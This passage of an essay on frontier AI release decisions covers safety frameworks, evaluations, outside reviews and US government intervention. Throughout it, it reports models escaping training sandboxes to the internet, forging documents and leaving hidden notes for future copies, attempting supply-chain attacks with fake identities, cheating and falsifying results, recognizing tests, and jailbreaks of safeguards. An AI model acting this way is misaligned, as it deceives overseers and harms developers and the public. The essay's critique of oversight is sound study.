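In November OpenAI set out its interim procedures, which IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarizes. OpenAI uses safety cases throughout training to get stronger evidence about how a model behaves. It accepted that this would slow releases, explaining that its ability to understand, align and secure models had to stay ahead of their capabilities. An incident on 20 September had supported this reasoning. A model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

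Some of the new procedures are strict rules. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, OpenAI halts the process that caused it. A central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The decision to release a model has no equivalent rule. An obvious reason is that wrongly cancelling a launch could cost a great deal of money, while wrongly stopping a research job only wastes some computing time. But a company also has the strongest motive to explain away a bad result when a launch is at stake.

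Safety cases could make release decisions better informed, because they address the actual model rather than one anticipated in 2023. They are also easier to criticize than a bare conclusion, since developers have to state their assumptions. However, OpenAI both writes the argument and decides whether it is convincing, whereas in nuclear power an outside regulator makes that decision.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

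Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The table gives some of their scores for how three leading developers make decisions.

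| What the framework provides | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 75% | 50% or more |
| An executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| A commitment to halt if safeguards fall short | 50% | 50% | 25% or less |
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% |

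Companies scored comparatively well for describing how they would make the decision, but badly for stating the standard it had to meet. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. All 12 scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference. These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. Anthropic's scores also seem to be based on its policy from before February 2026.

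The study tracked revisions to two frameworks. Google DeepMind's 2025 update replaced the named councils that reviewed its safety plans with an "appropriate governance function" and removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI research. xAI changed some of its commitments from "would" to "may". Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

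In the summer of 2026, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no other company scored above a C-. The institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. It was unclear, for example, which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

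The institute has long campaigned for stricter rules, so its panel may have graded harshly. But both assessments found the same weakness, and readers can check for it in the frameworks themselves.

### Badly chosen rules and unchecked judgement

Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview is a good argument for judgement. Its thresholds would have allowed it to release the model generally. A literal reading of its weapons threshold would also have treated many ordinary models as exceptionally dangerous.

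A shared threshold could be just as badly chosen. OpenAI's leaders want companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model passes an agreed level of ability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without passing the next level.

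When a company promises only to weigh everything carefully, almost any decision is consistent with that promise, so outsiders cannot show that the company has broken it. For example, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone and defended the decision with the same system card, in which it judged catastrophic risk to be low and called the model its best aligned so far.

The case for discretion is also much stronger when a company such as Anthropic uses it to add protections beyond those its policy requires. The worry is that executives will use the same discretion to relax a threshold when they want to launch. A framework could let executives add protections freely, but require them to publish their reasons for relaxing a threshold before the release and get the agreement of someone with no stake in it. A badly worded rule would sometimes delay a harmless model, but the company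 could correct the wording openly.

Such a system would have allowed the restrictions on Mythos Preview and would also have required someone outside Anthropic to agree that the weapons threshold should not be read literally.

### What records would settle the matter

The most useful record would be a dated list, written before the final tests, of the results that would lead to a general release, a limited release or no release. Investigators could then compare that list with the test results and the release decision. For Mythos Preview, such a record could show whether Anthropic had planned a general release until it saw the hacking results.

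They would also need every recommendation from groups such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and a record of how leadership responded to each. If executives nearly always followed recommendations to delay, their power to overrule the group would matter less than critics fear. The records would have to include models that the companies never released, and earlier drafts of the frameworks, which could show whether a company changed a threshold after a model came close to it.

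The four outside groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 may not see much of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a launch more frankly than in a formal report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

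OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research has better terms for publishing. According to the text Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. However, the first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they may reveal little about how executives weigh the results when a model is ready to launch.

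## Whether the results are strong and independent enough to decide a release

If a company's tests can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, the company could write clear release rules, follow them exactly and still launch a dangerous model. Executives who wanted the evidence to decide would have to rely on judgement, and to outsiders they would look much like executives who had never meant to use the evidence. In the earlier calculation about 2,000 models, a test that missed most of the dangerous ones was too weak to change a sensible decision.

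Weak results are also easy to use for other purposes. People can cite an ambiguous score to defend a launch, or an inconclusive study to justify running another study. Officials who gradually absorb such results may come to believe something false.

Even a strong test can mislead if the developer runs it and reports only favorable results. Outsiders could correct this, but they need enough time and access to learn more than the developer chooses to tell them.

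### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. By February 2026, this had happened to most of Anthropic's automated tests of whether a model could take over AI research. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company said it was relying mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. None of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

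In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing level of protection. But he thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and could not be trusted to give the right answer for a later model.

People who work with a model every day may notice failures that no benchmark measures, so their opinions are useful. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and they can misjudge their own experience. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, it considered the trend in benchmark scores alongside its staff survey, but its conclusion still depended on how it converted productivity into progress.

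The substitutes have not become much stronger since. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence because its best tests had saturated. In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company's judgements about new models were "a function of vibes", though he thought most of the resulting decisions were good.

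Mowshowitz's example from biology shows that a harder test doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on open-ended scientific problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so scores could still rise a long way. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion.

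OpenAI does set numerical thresholds for biology, based mostly on how well human experts do. It compared these with GPT-6 Astra's scores on four tests of whether the model could give novices meaningful help. Because the model refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated what the score would be if every refusal counted as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
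| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra is above the threshold in the third test depends on how its refusals are interpreted. OpenAI took the cautious reading, counted three of the four tests as passed, and treated the model as High. But it suspects that the third and fourth tests are at or near saturation and may retire both, which would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it didn't.

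At the same time, OpenAI had to rebuild its tests for the Critical level in biology. It retired two of its three tests and added three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra did not cross the Critical threshold on any of the four tests now in use, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology. That conclusion rested largely on tests OpenAI was using for the first time, and the company expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more.

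Saturation can also come much faster than testers expect. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test clearly separated those two models, but it can't show whether the next model is more dangerous than GPT-6.2 Astra unless testers look at speed or cost.

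### What a score leaves open

A successful attack on Zero Energy shows that a model can do at least that much. UK AISI believes the models' real abilities are probably greater, since better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the result.

In other respects the network was easier to attack than a real one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection but no security staff to notice the intruder. UK AISI had switched off one of Windows' main defences because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped review the network, called the result a significant step up but warned against taking it as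 proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two models that beat Zero Energy, took a median of 42.6 hours to do so. If the testers had stopped every run after a day, they would have recorded most as failures. UK AISI has found that raising the limits on computing power changes how capable a model seems and how fast the best models appear to improve. Scores can also be too high because models cheat, which UK AISI found in all of its hacking evaluations.

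Tests of behaviour can also miss the worst behaviour, because it may be rare. If a model breaks its instructions in 1 run out of 250, a tester who makes 100 runs has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even 1,000 clean runs would show only that the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, and customers may give a popular model millions of tasks. A developer therefore can't show that a model will never do something dangerous, though one good example is enough to show that it does.

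### Models that recognize a test

Relying on these results assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it treats the situation as unreal.

Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, found low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that these rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test and Apollo had only a short time to evaluate it. In one simulation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned a possible test in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%.

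These percentages count only the runs in which the model wrote down its suspicion. UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without written reasoning. Astra solved problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of them in training. Astra may also be able to notice a test without writing that down, and the percentages would miss those runs.

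Even if a model misbehaves only when it believes a scenario is artificial, it can do real harm when that belief is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and the targets were real.

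Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real work. OpenAI gave Astra more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had earlier given to Codex, its coding agent, and simulated the results of Astra's actions. Astra mentioned grading or monitoring about as often in these simulations as in real use, which suggests that it could not easily tell them apart. It received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. For everyday coding, this is better evidence than an invented scenario, but it can't show much about situations that OpenAI's staff have never been in.

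### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has asked METR to check its arguments about risk. The first review covered a pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw the unredacted draft and other internal material, received written answers and interviewed staff (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Four later reviews show how far an outside reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion without accepting its argument.

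In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), the company showed it a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, which it thought might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

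METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but it came too late to inform the release decision.

The next review was harsher. The February 2026 *Risk Report* argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few participants, its questions were too coarse and it was poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In the report, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

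METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the launch, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR wrote a second version of its review to cover the expected changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still includes complaints about how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys and about the neglect of partial automation, so the changes evidently did not settle the main dispute. By August, Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for automated research, though possibly for other reasons.

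METR had much less material for its review of the August report's section on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their own work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

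This agreement is less useful for future decisions than it sounds. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the same argument doesn't apply to a more capable model.

METR had far better access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 later that month, it decided that the threshold for automated research had still not been reached. Mowshowitz argued that METR's estimates gave Anthropic no basis for saying so with confidence.

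METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic for reasons other than the ones Anthropic gave, and it said so in public, which weakens the objection that it always ends up agreeing with the company. Timing is a more serious limit. Each of these reviews came after people were already using the models, so they could affect only later releases.

### When outsiders find something bad

In an unusually direct warning in 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either to the public or to its own staff. Apollo had tested that version in situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs.

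Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version in May. The company said its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, which were also too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set the model up. It traced this partly to a set of training examples it had accidentally left out. Because it believed the final version was much better, it did not ask for a comparable outside assessment of that version.

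Anthropic did not sell the version that Apollo had tested, so it would be unfair to say it ignored the advice. Apollo's scenarios also pushed the model strongly towards its goal, so they may have exaggerated how often it would deceive people in practice. But Apollo's finding was still a reason to test again, and without a second outside test, the public had to rely on Anthropic's own claim that the repair had worked.

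UK AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because it concerned a model OpenAI was about to sell. The institute had seen models attack real open-source software projects, and had experienced such an incident itself. It described an exercise with seven models and 122 runs in which agents took sustained action against real people and organizations. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued one of these attacks, then built a simulation to test whether other models would do the same.

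The simulation gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, with internet access apparently left on by mistake. Other language models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it could not reach a real system. Astra sometimes tried to plant malicious code in software outside the challenge. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

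Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that UK AISI found Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These figures are widely quoted, but OpenAI's system card gives a lower one for Astra from UK AISI's testing, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two Astra figures may come from different sets of runs or count different actions as an attack. When the testers stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the card's figure fell to 2 of 500 runs. At that rate, which matches the earlier example, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would probably have seen no attacks.

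The test came before the release, so OpenAI knew of the problem when it decided to launch. OpenAI included the 12% figure in the system card on launch day, 3 September. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, and most of the public probably heard of the problem weeks after the launch. In its launch-day summary, OpenAI said that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, but it left out the institute's result. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, published by the security company Socket, criticizes the launch announcement for a similar omission.

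The two sets of tests gave opposite results on which model is safer. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol often attacked forbidden systems and Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra attacked more often than Sol. Both results may be accurate for their scenarios, in which case neither supports a general statement that Astra stays within its limits. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to explain how its test related to the model's training and to the break-in, and added a warning that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

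OpenAI still had grounds for releasing the model. UK AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and OpenAI was adding monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, though it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply. UK AISI considered Astra's awareness of the simulation the main weakness of its results. But these are arguments for relying on the safeguards around the model, and UK AISI warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less dependable as models improve. The finding does not seem to have delayed the launch or changed its terms.

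Outsiders have had more effect when they found flaws that a company could fix. In 2025 CAISI found that an attacker could get past the protections of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, then control the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's statement. UK AISI found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, with a similar outcome.

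A company can easily accept such findings, because a one-day repair doesn't force it to choose between safety and its release schedule, and its engineers can check whether the attack still works. Nobody has a one-day fix for a model's tendency to exceed its instructions, or a quick way to confirm that the tendency is gone.

### Time, access and permission to publish

Apollo had three days to test Astra, with fast access to the model's visible reasoning for two of them. It couldn't see Sol's reasoning at all, so it compared Astra's awareness of tests with GPT-5.5's. UK AISI ran out of time to test how well Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent, the situation that matters most. In long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning that UK AISI expected were missing.

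Some evaluators have had more time. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, met with the company roughly every week, and used special configurations of the models to help it find weaknesses. METR had 11 weeks with Anthropic's data in 2026. But both were studying something that lasted longer than one launch.

Competition between governments may leave less time for tests before a launch. In September 2026 the United States asked to test new models before UK AISI does. If a company kept its launch date, going second would leave UK AISI, which was already short of time, with even less time to test.

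Permission to publish varies as much as access. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any of the text, but METR reported that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. In November, however, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that explaining what was speeding up the company's research would reveal commercial secrets and show rivals how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

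This may be a good reason, but readers can't judge it without seeing what is missing. METR partly addresses this with a redaction statement, keeping the right to tell readers whether a company removed anything and whether the report's conclusions depended on the missing parts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, includes a similar statement. The statement can't replace the missing evidence, but it makes it harder for a company to hide an important finding unnoticed.

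Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies. The companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A tester in this position still depends on a company to invite it back, and could be tempted to soften a report for that reason. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it has resisted that temptation.

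Outside review can be useful even before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The next month, gathering material for METR's review led staff to notice a set of records that the search had missed, and they found a fourth case from January. Anthropic might have discovered the gap without the review. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

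### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

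The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs some rules, because staff who work with testers handle secrets that rivals or hackers would want. Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule while doing something useful for safety.

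Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one of them apparently over contact with an evaluator, may send the next evaluator only what the lawyers have approved. METR would then get less information, which might make its report look more favourable. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing exactly what its staff may tell an approved tester without asking first.

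David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the Astra system card, resigned at about the same time. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's view that the companies are not being nearly careful enough and that the remedy must go deeper than specific rules or new laws. Because Robinson knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI turned test results into published conclusions, the resignation is evidence that the process had serious problems, though it doesn't identify a particular result that the company misused.

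### How to test the tests

Researchers could measure how good an evaluation is by testing it on models whose faults they already know. They would train some models to have a hidden dangerous tendency, leave others unchanged, and give testers the whole set without labels. The testers would say which models they would hold back. Researchers could then calculate the share of dangerous models the evaluation catches and the share of safe ones it wrongly flags, the two numbers a decision-maker needs. UK AISI has run an exercise of this kind on ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

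A planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself, so finding it would not prove that a test works on a real model. Missing it would be more informative, and a company shouldn't use a test that misses planted faults to reassure the public.

Testers could also publish predictions before a launch, such as how often a model will exceed its instructions in ordinary use, and compare them with what the monitors record afterwards. After several models, people would know whose predictions to trust. This would work for common misbehaviour but not for catastrophes, which are too rare to count and too harmful to wait for.

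To find out whether outside results are independent enough to matter, we would need to see how a company responds when an outsider with adequate time and access examines a model's final version, advises against release, and is free to publish that advice before launch. The company might hold the model back, or release it and explain why the tester was wrong. Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4 came close to this, but the public learned of it on launch day, and it was about a version Anthropic had already replaced.

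## Whether governments act on results when a model is due for release

A company can accept a tester's bad result and launch anyway, but it can't easily ignore a government with legal power over its product. In June 2026 the US government used such power against Anthropic, which switched off its two newest models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of a model to about 20 customers at the White House's request. Both interventions came as CAISI was getting access to more models than ever.

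### The May agreements and the June executive order

On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their own agreements at the same time. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

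The announcement did not say how many of the 40 had changed a release. The centre was politically weak. No law guaranteed its existence, and in April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked Burns's ties to Anthropic.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves the "determination" to the director of the NSA, the government's electronic spy agency, after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

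A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from this limited release, though many accounts describe them as 30 days before public release.

All of this is voluntary, and the order specifies that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

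Another gap in the order is that it sets a threshold for reviewing a model but doesn't specify what should happen if the review goes badly. A high score leads only to an invitation for the developer to let the government examine the model more closely. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify for review.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

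Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had classifiers to block hacking requests and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to the organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company told the US government about the launch several times and the government did not object. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private groups and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

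Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

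On the afternoon of 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Soon after five o'clock, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get permission before any foreigner could use the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about ten o'clock it had switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to point out that the letter would have this effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

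The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused (Tom's Hardware). Anthropic's side says the 90-minute demand came without details of the threat.

### What evidence did officials have?

The government had a report from Amazon, whose researchers prompted Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The letter to Anthropic gave no specifics, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. A US official later told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. The official did not say whether the tests came before or after the letter, and the results are not public.

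Anthropic's own tests suggested that the finding was minor. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the contents. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order and warning that it could weaken the country's defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

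One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. On this view, it doesn't matter much that GPT-5.5 can do what Fable did in the report, because the jailbreak is evidence about Fable's safeguards, and only those safeguards kept much more dangerous abilities from the public.

Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. Amazon's technique got requests within that margin past the classifiers, but in Anthropic's view it did not unlock the dangerous abilities they were meant to block. Which argument is right depends on whether the technique could be extended to dangerous requests. The government was well placed to test this but has not published an answer.

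The jailbreak exposed a flaw in Fable's safeguards, so it is hard to see why it would lead the order to cover Mythos 5 as well, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected organizations. Officials had a separate worry about those organizations. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

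A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some accounts identified as that company, denied any link with China. But the dispute over the telecoms company fits the export control order better than the jailbreak does, because export controls are designed to restrict foreign access and are poorly suited to making a company repair a classifier.

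Amazon's finding probably determined when the government acted, since it had let the launch go ahead and stepped in within a day of hearing about the jailbreak. But the finding can't explain the whole decision. Officials already feared what Mythos could do and distrusted Anthropic, which made it, and the Pentagon had been in a dispute with the company for months. One source familiar with the government's thinking complained about the company itself, citing a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

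### How the restriction ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official, the company wanted to show that it had already fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and Anthropic had to make more. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, note that it was unclear which steps had satisfied officials. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to general sale the next day.

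Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. If so, the classifier did little to keep attackers from getting help finding those flaws, although it may have made similar techniques harder to use on Fable.

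CAISI's opinion is public only through other people's accounts. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the order looks excessive. But CAISI had reportedly rejected Anthropic's first repairs. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a flaw that needs fixing, but outsiders cannot check without CAISI's report.

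As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for testing. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same work and the technique was narrow. It might score higher on ease of use, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The draft isn't neutral, because Anthropic wrote it just after being punished by the government. Still, an agreed scale would have given officials a better basis for acting than a phone call.

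### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House asked it to limit the launch. A source cited in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold) said that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Lutnick had reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release the model publicly without approval (Techopedia).

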